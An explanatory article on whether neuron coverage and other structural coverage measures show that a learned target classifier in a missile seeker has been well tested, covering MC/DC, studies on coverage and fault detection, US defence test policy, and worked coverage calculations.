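# Neuron coverage and other structural coverage measures as evidence that a learned weapon component has been thoroughly tested

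## What coverage shows in ordinary software, and why it was carried over to neural networks

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's internal structure a set of tests has exercised. In ordinary software, that structure is the code's statements, branches and conditions. Engineers run a test set, which is a collection of inputs with their expected results, while a tool records which parts of the code ran, and they report the result as a percentage. Since 2017, researchers have proposed similar measures for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data. A weapon may contain such a network, for instance to tell one kind of vehicle from another in a camera image. The weapon's test report may then include a coverage figure for this learned component as evidence of thorough testing. The measures for networks get much of their credibility from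 the older measures for code, which have a more mixed record than their reputation suggests.

### Neural networks and the seeker example

A neural network is a large calculation made of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 and −3 and a constant of zero. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6, so the activation is 0.4. If the second input rises to 0.4, the sum falls to −0.2 and the activation is zero.

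Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and they are usually unknown.

The example here is an imaginary missile with an infrared camera in its nose. The camera belongs to the seeker, the part that finds and follows a target. A classifier in the seeker takes a 64-by-64-pixel image and returns four scores, one each for tank, military truck, civilian vehicle and empty background. It has three hidden layers of 600, 300 and 100 ReLU neurons, for a total of 1,000 hidden neurons, and about 2.7 million weights. A real classifier would probably be larger and have a more complex layout, but this one keeps the arithmetic easy. The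 missile also runs ordinary handwritten code around the classifier, including the code that decides whether to break off the attack.

### Covering one decision by hand

A missile might be programmed to abort its attack if it has lost track of the target or if the classifier's best score is too low. In code this is one decision with two conditions, `if A or B then abort := true`, where A is "track lost" and B is "score too low".

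Statement coverage requires only that every statement run at least once, which one test with A true and B false achieves. Branch coverage, which avionics engineers call decision coverage, requires that the decision evaluate to both true and false, so a second test with both conditions false completes it. These two tests would still pass if the programmer had left B out of the decision, because B is false in both.

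Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) fixes that problem by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The table below gives the outcomes of the intended decision and three mistaken versions for every combination of condition values.

| A: track lost | B: score too low | A or B (intended) | A alone | A and B | exactly one of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
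| true | false | abort | abort | continue | abort |
| false | true | abort | continue | continue | abort |
| false | false | continue | continue | continue | continue |
| true | true | abort | abort | abort | continue |

The first and third rows differ only in A, the second and third differ only in B, and the outcome changes in each pair. Three tests therefore give full MC/DC, and they expose both the forgotten condition and the "and" typed in place of "or". They miss the mistake in the last column, where the programmer wrote an exclusive "or". All three tests would pass with MC/DC at 100%, but the missile would continue its attack whenever the track was lost and the score was low at the same time.

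Only the fourth row catches that mistake, but running every row quickly becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC but up to 2ⁿ for all combinations. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) report in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the software of five airborne systems contained two expressions with 36 or more conditions. Testing all combinations of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, whereas MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests. The designers of MC/DC knowingly gave up testing every combination to keep the number of tests manageable.

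### What the avionics standard uses coverage for

These measures matter most in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that the US standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised it in *AC 20-115C* (2013) as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. The standard grades software by the harm a failure could do. Statement coverage applies to levels A, B and C, decision coverage to A and B, and MC/DC only to level A, which is for software whose failure could prevent a safe flight and landing (Chen, 2023, *Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C*).

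The order of work matters more than the percentages. Engineers first derive tests from the requirements, which state what the software must do, and check that every requirement has its tests. Only then do they measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Hayhurst and colleagues, of NASA, the FAA and two avionics manufacturers, wrote about the standard's predecessor, DO-178B. They stress that this approach differs from "structural testing", in which the tester reads the code and writes tests to run it. A tester who starts from the code will never notice a requirement that nobody implemented, and is apt to assume that whatever the code does is correct.

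Coverage in this scheme checks the requirements and the tests, and its most useful product is the list of code that did not run. In *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, a presentation from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore and Banks (2021) give three possible explanations for incomplete coverage when every test passes. The software may be right but the requirements incomplete, the requirements may be right but the software may do something extra, or both may be right but the test set too small. Some of the code that did not run may also be dead (unreachable) or deliberately switched off in the configuration under test.

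In an example from the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues, a requirement calls for "A and exactly one of B, C". The programmer types B instead of A, so the code computes "B and exactly one of B, C". Four tests derived from the requirement all happen to pass. They would achieve full MC/DC on correct code, but they do not achieve it on this code. Because of this gap, the engineer goes back to the requirement to write the missing test and finds the error, which the four tests had not revealed.

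*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) reports a similar case on a real spacecraft, a scientific satellite whose orientation was controlled by about 6,000 lines of C. Dupuy and Leveson first tested the software against its specification, then used MC/DC analysis to find the code those tests had not covered. Much of it was error handling, such as code for a backup magnetometer that no test had used and checks for sensor failures that no test had simulated. Some was dead code, which the developers removed. Examining one gap revealed a serious error. An early version had recorded the solar paddles as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. A later version used four bits, one for each paddle, so "all deployed" became 15, but several places in the code still compared the value with 1. With the paddles deployed, the controller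 therefore used the figures for a satellite with its paddles stowed. The two sets of figures were so close that the simulations looked normal.

Every extra test that MC/DC required in that study concerned an important feature. Testing to any weaker criterion would have missed one fault, though it turned out to be harmless. The coverage work took about 40% of the testing time. The two researchers point out that they studied only one program, but it is a good example of coverage serving the purpose the standard sets for it.

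Ashmore and Banks state that full coverage does not guarantee error-free code, even when the tests also cover every requirement. The exclusive "or" in the missile shows why. Tests that cover the code run it with only some values, and it could still give wrong answers for others.

### Whether code coverage predicts the faults a test set finds

Outside avionics, people often treat the coverage percentage as a score and assume that a test set with 90% coverage is better at finding faults than one with 60%. Inozemtseva and Holmes tested this assumption in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), using five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. From the tests the developers had written, they drew 31,000 random test sets in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. To count faults, they used mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate change,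 such as a reversed branch condition. A test set "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

When test set size was ignored, coverage looked like an excellent predictor of the share of all mutants killed. The rank correlation between the two, Kendall's τ, was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. But larger test sets cover more code and also kill more mutants, whatever their quality. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of equal size, the correlation always dropped, typically to a low or moderate level. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from above 0.8 to almost zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage hardly helped, since all three kinds they measured ranked the test sets almost identically.

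They concluded that low coverage can reveal under-tested code but that high coverage does not show that a test set is effective. They also said that the MC/DC rule in avionics may raise costs without raising quality, but this claim goes further than their data. Their strictest measure was related to MC/DC but required all 2ⁿ combinations of a decision's n conditions, and even the developers' complete test sets reached only 9% to 70% on it. Level A software has to reach 100% of MC/DC, and some earlier studies had found that coverage is linked to fault detection only when coverage is near its maximum. The avionics standard also does not use coverage to rank test sets drawn at random.

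At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues (2014) reported an apparently opposite result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*. They compared test sets across about 250 Java projects, each with its own set, because a developer normally has only one test set to judge. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed better than branch or path coverage did, and adding the size of the test set to the model did not improve the prediction.

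Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes were among the eight researchers who tried to settle the matter in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that holding test set size fixed is the wrong experiment, because developers write tests to exercise behaviour, not to reach a set number. Coverage and size rise together, so fixing one must weaken any correlation between the other and fault detection, and this weakening does not show which of them causes faults to be found.

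They also found a statistical problem in studies that score a single fault as found or missed. If nearly every test set finds the fault, the results barely vary, so coverage has little to correlate with. In their data, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool revealed one particular real fault. A random tenth of the pool catches that fault 91% of the time, and even a perfect predictor could then show a correlation of only 0.56. This second objection applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many mutants that each test set caught, than to later work on individual faults.

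Chen and colleagues then ran a different comparison on 231 real faults from Java projects. They built test sets one test at a time, keeping a test only if it covered something new, and compared the set at each step with a random selection of the same size. On average, the sets chosen by coverage found the faults more often, until no remaining test could add coverage. So coverage carries information beyond the size of the test set. But when the researchers cut fault-finding test sets down to smaller ones that still had full coverage, the smaller sets lost a substantial part of the ability to find faults. A tester can reasonably use code coverage to choose the next test. The evidence is much weaker for using it to estimate how many faults remain, and full coverage is a poor reason to stop testing.

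### Why code coverage is nearly empty for a network

Code coverage has almost nothing to measure in the seeker's classifier. The code that runs the network is short. For each neuron in each layer, it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds them up and applies ReLU, then picks the class with the highest score after the last layer. The computer runs the multiplication line about 2.7 million times for each image. The ReLU step may contain a branch ("if the sum is positive, keep it, otherwise output zero"), but all 1,000 hidden neurons share it, so a single image will almost certainly exercise both outcomes. Because the branch has only one condition, MC/DC adds nothing to branch coverage there. Covering the step that picks the highest score might take a second image.

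The classifier's quality depends on its weights, which a coverage tool treats as data. Replacing them with random numbers would make the classifier useless without changing its code coverage. By contrast, an ordinary program with real branching can remain only partly covered after many tests. Chen ran 1,000 random tests on TCAS, a small C program. The first 50 covered 57% of the statements and 24% of the MC/DC goals, and all 1,000 left 16% of the MC/DC goals unmet.

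*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared code coverage with a new measure, neuron coverage, on fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, recognising objects in photographs, steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of each network's Python code, and for most networks one input was enough. With activations rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the threshold set at 0.75, the same ten inputs gave the following neuron coverage figures.

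| Task | Code coverage | Neuron coverage, three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
| Objects in photographs | 100% | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Steering a car | 100% | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |
| Malicious PDF files | 100% | 19.8%, 17.3%, 17.3% |
| Malicious Android apps | 100% | 16.8%, 10%, 28.6% |

The left-hand column is enough to reject code coverage, even though it counts only Python lines and leaves out the compiled libraries underneath. Code coverage reaches 100% after one input, so it gives a careful test set and a careless one the same score. Pei and colleagues concluded from the right-hand column that neuron coverage is a significantly better measure of how comprehensive the testing is, but the figures show only that it is harder to reach 100%. The share of pixels that have ever reached full brightness would also start low and rise as images were added,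 and nobody would offer that as evidence about a target classifier.

Pei and colleagues argued for neuron coverage by analogy with statement coverage. If a program has a bug that appears for only one rare input value, random tests will almost never reach the faulty statement, and a coverage tool will show that the statement never ran. They reasoned that each neuron in a network responds to some feature of the input, and that a neuron with zero activation has no influence on the neurons after it, so a neuron that stayed inactive through all the tests is something like a statement that never ran. Their example was a network that distinguishes faces from cars but misclassifies a face with a red nose. No test image had made the "nose" and "red" neurons respond strongly together. For the seeker, a similar case might be a bus under a camouflage net, where no test image had activated the "windows"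 and "netting" neurons together.

The analogy is loose in at least one respect. A statement either runs or does not, but every neuron computes a number for every image, so somebody has to choose the value above which it counts as covered. It is harder to say whether the reasoning of the avionics standard applies to networks, since individual neurons have no corresponding written requirements.

The idea still spread quickly. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers on coverage for neural networks, the earliest from 2017, and traced the measures back to statement, branch and path coverage. They found an underlying assumption that tests are more likely to uncover errors when they explore more of a network's behaviour. Inozemtseva and Holmes had tested much the same assumption on Java programs three years before *DeepXplore*. Harel-Canada,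 Wang and colleagues (2020) drew that parallel in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, where they questioned the assumption for neuron coverage.

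## What military and aviation authorities ask of testing

The avionics standard sets a structural coverage goal for each level of critical handwritten code. The US Department of Defense has two binding texts on testing that would apply to the seeker's classifier, a directive and a manual, and neither sets such a goal for neurons or any other part of a network. The directive requires realistic tests of the weapon's performance. The manual requires testers to define their own criteria for adequate testing, and its example criteria concern the test data. The department has also published two non-binding guidebooks. All four Defense Department texts may change, because in June 2026 the White House ordered revisions to the directive and to related policies and guidance.

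### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

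The imaginary missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank for it to follow, and autonomous if the operator fires it into a valley to attack whatever tanks it finds there. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general class such as "tanks" does not. The same classifier could therefore be used in either kind of weapon.

The duty to test is the same for both. The directive requires rigorous verification that a system meets its specification and validation that it suits its purpose. It also requires realistic developmental testing, while engineers are still building and correcting the system, and realistic operational testing, which shows whether the weapon works in mission conditions. Testers must confirm that any AI in the weapon is "robust according to design requirements" and that the programme can quickly reprogram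 the algorithms on new data. Later changes to the weapon need testing too.

Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon in a review before formal development and in another before fielding. The directive exempts from these reviews some defensive systems that attack objects under an operator's supervision, such as those protecting bases and ships from incoming fire, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing duties.

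Before the weapon is fielded, the officials must verify that testing has assessed its performance, reliability, effectiveness and other qualities under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The assessment must match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to target. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) restates this as a review of the "adequacy and completeness" of testing, words that do not appear in the directive.

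The paraphrase makes a coverage figure look more relevant than it is. The word "completeness" suggests that a percentage could show how much of some known whole the tests had covered. The directive requires evidence of how the weapon performs. Neuron coverage of 95% does not provide that evidence, because the figure would be the same if the classifier had labelled every image wrongly.

How much evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without saying what level is acceptable. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. As in the avionics standard, the requirements are stricter where a failure could do more harm, but the directive does not specify a test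 measure for each level of harm.

One provision resembles structural coverage. When software changes after the initial operational test, testers must identify any new operating states of the weapon, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require further tests of each new or revised state. An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system" (a vector is a list of numbers). For the missile, the states might be searching, tracking, attacking and aborting, and a tester could check that the tests had reached all of them.

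The provision is practical only for states that engineers can list in advance. Read literally, the definition would also cover the list of 1,000 activations inside the classifier, but almost every new image produces a new list, so engineers could never finish testing them all. The provision is therefore a poor basis for requiring neuron coverage.

### Adequacy criteria in Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.101, took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational tests and also live-fire tests, which examine how well a weapon destroys its targets and survives attack. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the seeker's classifier did. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, as well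 as generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The department plans to update the manual when test procedures for these have matured. A missile that used reinforcement learning to learn to steer would still have to meet the directive's testing duties, but the manual would contain no procedures for testing that component.

For the systems it covers, the manual requires operational test agencies to define adequacy criteria, which are rules for deciding when testing has been sufficient. The criteria must account for how heavily these systems depend on data.

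The first is a measure of the test set's diversity, which the manual describes as how similar the test set is to the training data. If nearly all the seeker's test images came from the same desert flights as its training images, a high test score would show mainly that the classifier works on images from those flights. The manual gives no formula for the difference and no minimum value. More difference is not always better, since photographs of kitchens would be very unlike the training data but useless for testing a tank classifier.

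A tester could measure the difference from the pixels, from recorded conditions such as season and terrain, or from the network's activations. Surprise coverage, a structural measure, uses activations to judge how widely the test inputs spread in their distance from the training data, so it could serve as a measure of the kind in the manual's first example. The manual's list of examples is not exhaustive, so a programme could even propose neuron coverage as a criterion. But neither measure is acceptable by default under the manual, and the programme would have to show why the measure it chose was a good reason to stop testing.

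The manual's second example measures whether the data contain the feature interactions found in the operating environment. An interaction is a combination of features that may jointly affect the result. The seeker's test set might include trucks under camouflage netting and trucks at dusk, but none under netting at dusk. If such trucks are common where the missile will operate, the test set has a gap, regardless of which neurons the existing images have activated.

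Pei and colleagues also worried about untested combinations when they proposed neuron coverage, but they tried to find them by looking at neurons. With the approach in the manual's second example, a test team that finds "truck, netting, dusk" missing knows which images to collect. If a neuron is inactive, nobody may know what kind of image would activate it, or whether any image from the battlefield could. But the manual's approach requires people to think of the relevant features first. If nobody records whether a vehicle's engine is hot, the team won't notice a gap in the data on hot and cold engines, even though engine heat greatly affects an infrared image.

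The meaning of a coverage figure depends on the data it describes as well as the criterion used. The Department of Defense distinguishes four data sets in the manual. Developers train the model on the training set and tune it with the validation set. They share the test set with the testers, so that both sides evaluate the finished model in the same way. The independent test set shares no items with the other three, and the developers never see it. It must represent actual operating conditions, including some unlike those in the training data, and it should grow over time.

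A developer could add images to the shared test set just to raise its structural coverage. The independent set is better protected from this, so a coverage figure for one set is not evidence about the other. The manual also requires test plans to relate the training and validation data to the test data, for instance by describing how well the data cover the expected operating conditions.

The manual also requires test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms such as access to the model's architecture and trained parameters. Testers need access to the network to read its activations and compute structural coverage, but a manufacturer may prefer to deliver a sealed product. The programme manager must also ensure that testers have access to the training data, because they need it to measure how far the test set differs from the training set.

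The manual also notes that several training runs on the same data may produce different models, and that compressing a model or converting it for other hardware can affect its behaviour. If the manufacturer retrains the classifier, or removes some neurons to fit it into the missile's small computer, the old coverage figure was measured on a network that is no longer in the weapon. A test team would have to rerun the tests on the final version and record its activations.

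### What the guidebooks add

The Department of Defense's most direct statement about coverage is in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). The guidebook defines coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood" and considers testing adequate when it samples these conditions comprehensively and thoroughly. It distinguishes this from code coverage, which it calls important for software components but which "does not necessarily give any indication of test adequacy and completeness" for the whole autonomous system.

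That remark concerns source code and is not an official verdict on neuron coverage, but the same reasoning applies. Code coverage and neuron coverage both describe what happened inside one component during the tests, and neither shows whether the weapon was tested in rain or smoke, or with decoys or civilian traffic present. If a test report doesn't define "coverage", a reader who knows the guidebook's definition could easily take "92% coverage" to describe operating conditions when the writer might have counted neurons.

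Testing a complex system under every combination of conditions is impossible. The guidebook lists factors such as weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and the behaviour of friendly forces, and estimates that the combinations could easily reach billions or trillions. Even twelve factors with six possible values each give 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations.

The department advises testing in stages. Testers begin with many cheap tests on individual components, such as the target detector and its camera, and use the results to find the conditions where performance is uncertain. They then run the expensive, more realistic tests under those conditions, since a test that the system will certainly pass or certainly fail provides little new evidence. If the realistic tests contradict the cheap ones, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation or its assumptions, and the team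 has to fix it and repeat the work. Testing then expands from components to the complete weapon.

Under the guidebook's method, an image is valuable when the testers do not know whether the classifier will get it right. Testers trying to maximise neuron coverage would instead choose images that activate neurons no earlier image had activated, even if they had no doubt about the result.

One of the guidebook's eleven test methods uses automated tools to examine the source code and find inputs that would lead to unacceptable decisions. The method is meant to find failures, and the guidebook does not treat the amount of code examined as a measure of test adequacy. It also stresses that no single method produces enough evidence. Testers have to combine results from simulation, mathematical analysis, live tests and other sources into one argument that the system is safe and effective. A structural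 coverage figure could be at most one item in that argument.

Covering the operating conditions does not show that testing was adequate either. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense cautions that two standard ways of choosing tests, covering arrays and designed experiments, may not be enough for machine learning. A covering array is a compact set of tests that includes, for example, every combination of values for any two of the chosen factors. In a designed experiment, testers try a limited number of conditions and estimate the results in between, which assumes that performance changes fairly smoothly from one tested condition to the next. Learned models often break that assumption. The seeker might recognise a tank at 1,000 and 1,500 metres but take it for a civilian vehicle at 1,230 metres because a few pixels have changed.

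Engineers know from physics that an aircraft's performance can change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they test carefully there. The guidebook explains that for most learned components, no theory predicts where sudden changes will occur, and they may be scattered throughout the range of conditions. Designed experiments therefore tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is.

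A test set could contain every pair of conditions and still miss a serious failure between the tested points, which weakens the second example in Manual 5000.101. The guidebook supports this argument with general properties of machine learning but doesn't give figures for how often such failures escape, so the size of the problem for a particular classifier is unknown. It advises assessing average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers can use adversarial search, in which they use each result to choose a next test that is more likely to expose a failure. Formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour, can sometimes put a limit on its largest errors.

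Both guidebooks are advisory, and the September one describes itself as "not a directive", so departing from them would not in itself break a rule. But an official reviewing a test report may well have read them, and would have good reason to ask which operating conditions a neuron coverage figure represents.

### The changes ordered in 2026

The US rules may change soon. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update of Directive 3000.09. It also requires a yearly review of the directive. In July, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update.

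By a second deadline, 3 October, the Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had to send the White House, for review, standardised methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in national security. The memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate" and allows classified versions, so some of the methods may never become public. It contains no position on structural measures, and a future official position is most likely to appear in these methods.

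The memorandum requires the department to bring all relevant policies and guidance into line with it and to review them annually. This could lead to changes in Manual 5000.101, although the memorandum does not name it. A test report should therefore give the version of each document that the programme followed.

Under the directive, testers check robustness against the design requirements. The White House defines robustness more broadly in the memorandum, as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Even a test set that covered every intended condition would not show robustness in this sense. For the seeker, testers would need images from outside the planned area and season, and would have to decide how far outside to go.

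### Britain and civil aviation

Joint Service Publication 936 (version 1.1, 13 November 2024) sets out Britain's defence policy on AI. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, cites it for the principle of "appropriate human oversight" of weapons. That principle concerns human control and does not specify how many tests a classifier needs or how to measure them.

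Military airworthiness authorities often borrow methods from civil aviation. The established civil coverage goals, in DO-178C, apply to code, so meeting them provides almost no evidence about the classifier.

For learned components, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, first set out in guidance documents called concept papers. The developer defines the conditions in which the component will operate, called its operational design domain. The developer must then show that the data are complete and representative for those conditions, and that the trained model performs well on data it has not seen. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, began working together on an industry standard for such components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

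EASA's approach, like the US manual's, relies on data and operating conditions. It also restores part of the reasoning behind DO-178C, because a description of the operating conditions can replace some of the written requirements, and a test team can check the data against that description. A programme that reports neuron coverage needs another reason to believe that an inactive neuron indicates a missing test.

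## Computing coverage of single neurons

Neuron coverage is easy to calculate, but the result depends heavily on settings that no standard specifies. In the example below, coverage of the same three-image test set ranges from 0% to 100% under different published rules.

### The procedure

1. Choose the layers whose neurons will count. For the seeker's classifier, these might be the three hidden layers, with 1,000 neurons in total.
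2. Run every image in the test set through the trained network.
3. Record the activation of each chosen neuron for each image.
4. Scale the activations to a common range if the measure compares them all with one threshold.
5. Apply the measure's rule to find which goals the test set has met. A goal may be a neuron, or a range of values for one neuron.
6. Divide the number of goals met by the total number of goals.

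For the seeker, a test set of 5,000 images produces 5 million activations. The tester can keep a running list of the goals met instead of storing every activation. A goal stays met once any image has met it, so adding images can never lower coverage.

### Neuron coverage by hand

Let N be the set of chosen neurons, |N| their number, T the test set and t the threshold. Neuron coverage, as Pei and colleagues describe it in words, is

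NC(T, t) = (number of neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one input in T) / |N|

Pei and colleagues write that a neuron is covered if "at least one" input activates it, but their formula has "for all inputs". Harel-Canada and colleagues reprinted the formula unchanged. A programmer who followed it would count only the neurons that every input activates, so the score could fall as the test set grew.

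Suppose a network has two hidden layers of three ReLU neurons each, and the test set has one image each of a tank, a truck and a bus. The table gives each neuron's activation, with the scaled value in brackets.

| Neuron | Tank | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (layer 1) | 4.0 (1.00) | 3.0 (1.00) | 2.0 (1.00) |
| B (layer 1) | 1.0 (0.25) | 1.5 (0.50) | 0 (0) |
| C (layer 1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1.0 (0.50) |
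| D (layer 2) | 2.0 (1.00) | 1.0 (1.00) | 3.0 (1.00) |
| E (layer 2) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.6 (0.60) | 1.5 (0.50) |
| F (layer 2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The tester scales activations as Pei and colleagues did. For each image and layer, the tester subtracts the layer's lowest activation from each neuron's activation, then divides by the difference between the layer's highest and lowest activations. For the tank image, activations in layer 1 range from 0 to 4.0, so neuron B's activation of 1.0 becomes 0.25.

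At a threshold of 0, the three images cover every neuron except F, so neuron coverage is 5/6, or 83%. At 0.75, they cover only A and D, so coverage is 2/6, or 33%.

### The DeepGauge measures

With a threshold of 0, neuron coverage counts neuron A as covered whether its activation reaches 2.0 or 4.0. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed finer measures, most of which compare a neuron's activation during testing with its range on the training set. To find that range, the tester runs the whole training set through the trained network before testing and records each neuron's lowest and highest activation. Ma and colleagues called the values within this range the neuron's major function region and those outside it the corner-case region, and they expected faults in both.

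K-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and makes every section a goal:

KMNC(T, k) = (number of sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

It uses the unscaled activations, since each neuron has its own range. With k = 4, the small network has 24 goals.

| Neuron | Training range | Sections reached | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 4.8 | second, third, fourth | 3 |
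| B | 0 to 2.4 | first, second, third | 3 |
| C | 0 to 4.8 | first | 1 |
| D | 0 to 2.4 | second, fourth | 2 |
| E | 0 to 3.2 | first, second | 2 |
| F | 0 to 1.6 | first | 1 |

The test set covers 12 of the 24 sections, or 50%. Neuron D's value of 3.0 for the bus is above its training range, so it covers none of the sections.

Two further measures count such excursions. If U is the number of neurons that go above their training range for at least one test input, and L the number that go below it, then neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage are

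NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = U / |N|

In the example, only D leaves its range, so U is 1 and L is 0. A ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number, so if its lowest training activation was 0, no image can take it below its range. In a network made entirely of such neurons, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

Top-k neuron coverage compares neurons with their neighbours and needs no training ranges:

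TKNC(T, k) = (number of neurons among the k most active in their layer for at least one input in T) / |N|

Ma and colleagues reasoned that the most active neurons in a layer indicate its main function, so a thorough test set should cause many different neurons to rank among the most active. In the example, A and D are the most active neurons in their layers for all three images.

| Measure | Goals met | Score | Needs training ranges |
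|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 5 of 6 | 83% | no |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2 of 6 | 33% | no |
| K-multisection, k = 4 | 12 of 24 | 50% | yes |
| K-multisection, k = 10 | 13 of 60 | 22% | yes |
| K-multisection, k = 100 | 14 of 600 | 2% | yes |
| Neuron boundary | 1 of 12 | 8% | yes |
| Strong neuron activation | 1 of 6 | 17% | yes |
| Top-1 | 2 of 6 | 33% | no |
| Top-2 | 5 of 6 | 83% | no |

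The k-multisection score drops as k rises because one image can reach at most one section of each neuron. A test set of m images therefore cannot score more than m/k, so three images cannot score above 3% when k = 100. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through VGG-19, an image classifier with 16,168 neurons by their count. They reported a score of 32.2% for k = 1,000 and 13.5% for k = 10,000, where no set of 5,000 photographs could have scored above 50%.

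A neuron's training range also depends on extreme values. If sun glare in a single training image had driven neuron A to 48, each of A's four sections would be 12 wide. All three test activations would fall in the first section, and the overall score would drop from 50% to 42%. Ma and colleagues tested how sensitive boundary coverage is to the edges of the range. On LeNet-1, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, 10,000 test images gave boundary coverage of 43.3%. When they widened each neuron's range by one standard deviation of its activations at each end, coverage fell to 8.7%.

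Test images that closely resemble the training images should rarely push neurons out of range, so a low boundary score doesn't mean the testing was careless. The score is better read as a rough indication of how unusual the test set is. It may therefore suit the first criterion in Manual 5000.101, which concerns the difference between test and training data, but there is no reason to aim for 100%.

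### Different rules under the same name

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and colleagues restated several of these measures. Three of the six researchers worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, so their versions could easily be used in defence work. For simplicity, they counted only upper limits in neuron boundary coverage, which makes it the same as strong neuron activation coverage and raises the example's score from 8% to 17%. They also counted a neuron as covered under the multisection measure only if the test set reached all of its sections. With k = 4, none of the example's six neurons meets that condition, so counting fully covered neurons gives 0%, whereas Ma and colleagues' formula gives 50%.

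The choice between > and ≥ can matter as much. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a study of safety testing for devices that stimulate the nervous system, counts a neuron as activated when its value is greater than or equal to the threshold, while Pei and colleagues require it to be greater. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero, so using ≥ with a threshold of 0 gives 100% coverage for any single image, including a blank one.

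*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as designed mainly for ReLU networks but easy to adapt to other activation functions. The adaptation is necessary for the sigmoid, an older function that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Because its result is always positive, every sigmoid neuron exceeds a threshold of 0 for every image unless the values are scaled.

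### How threshold and scaling move the figure

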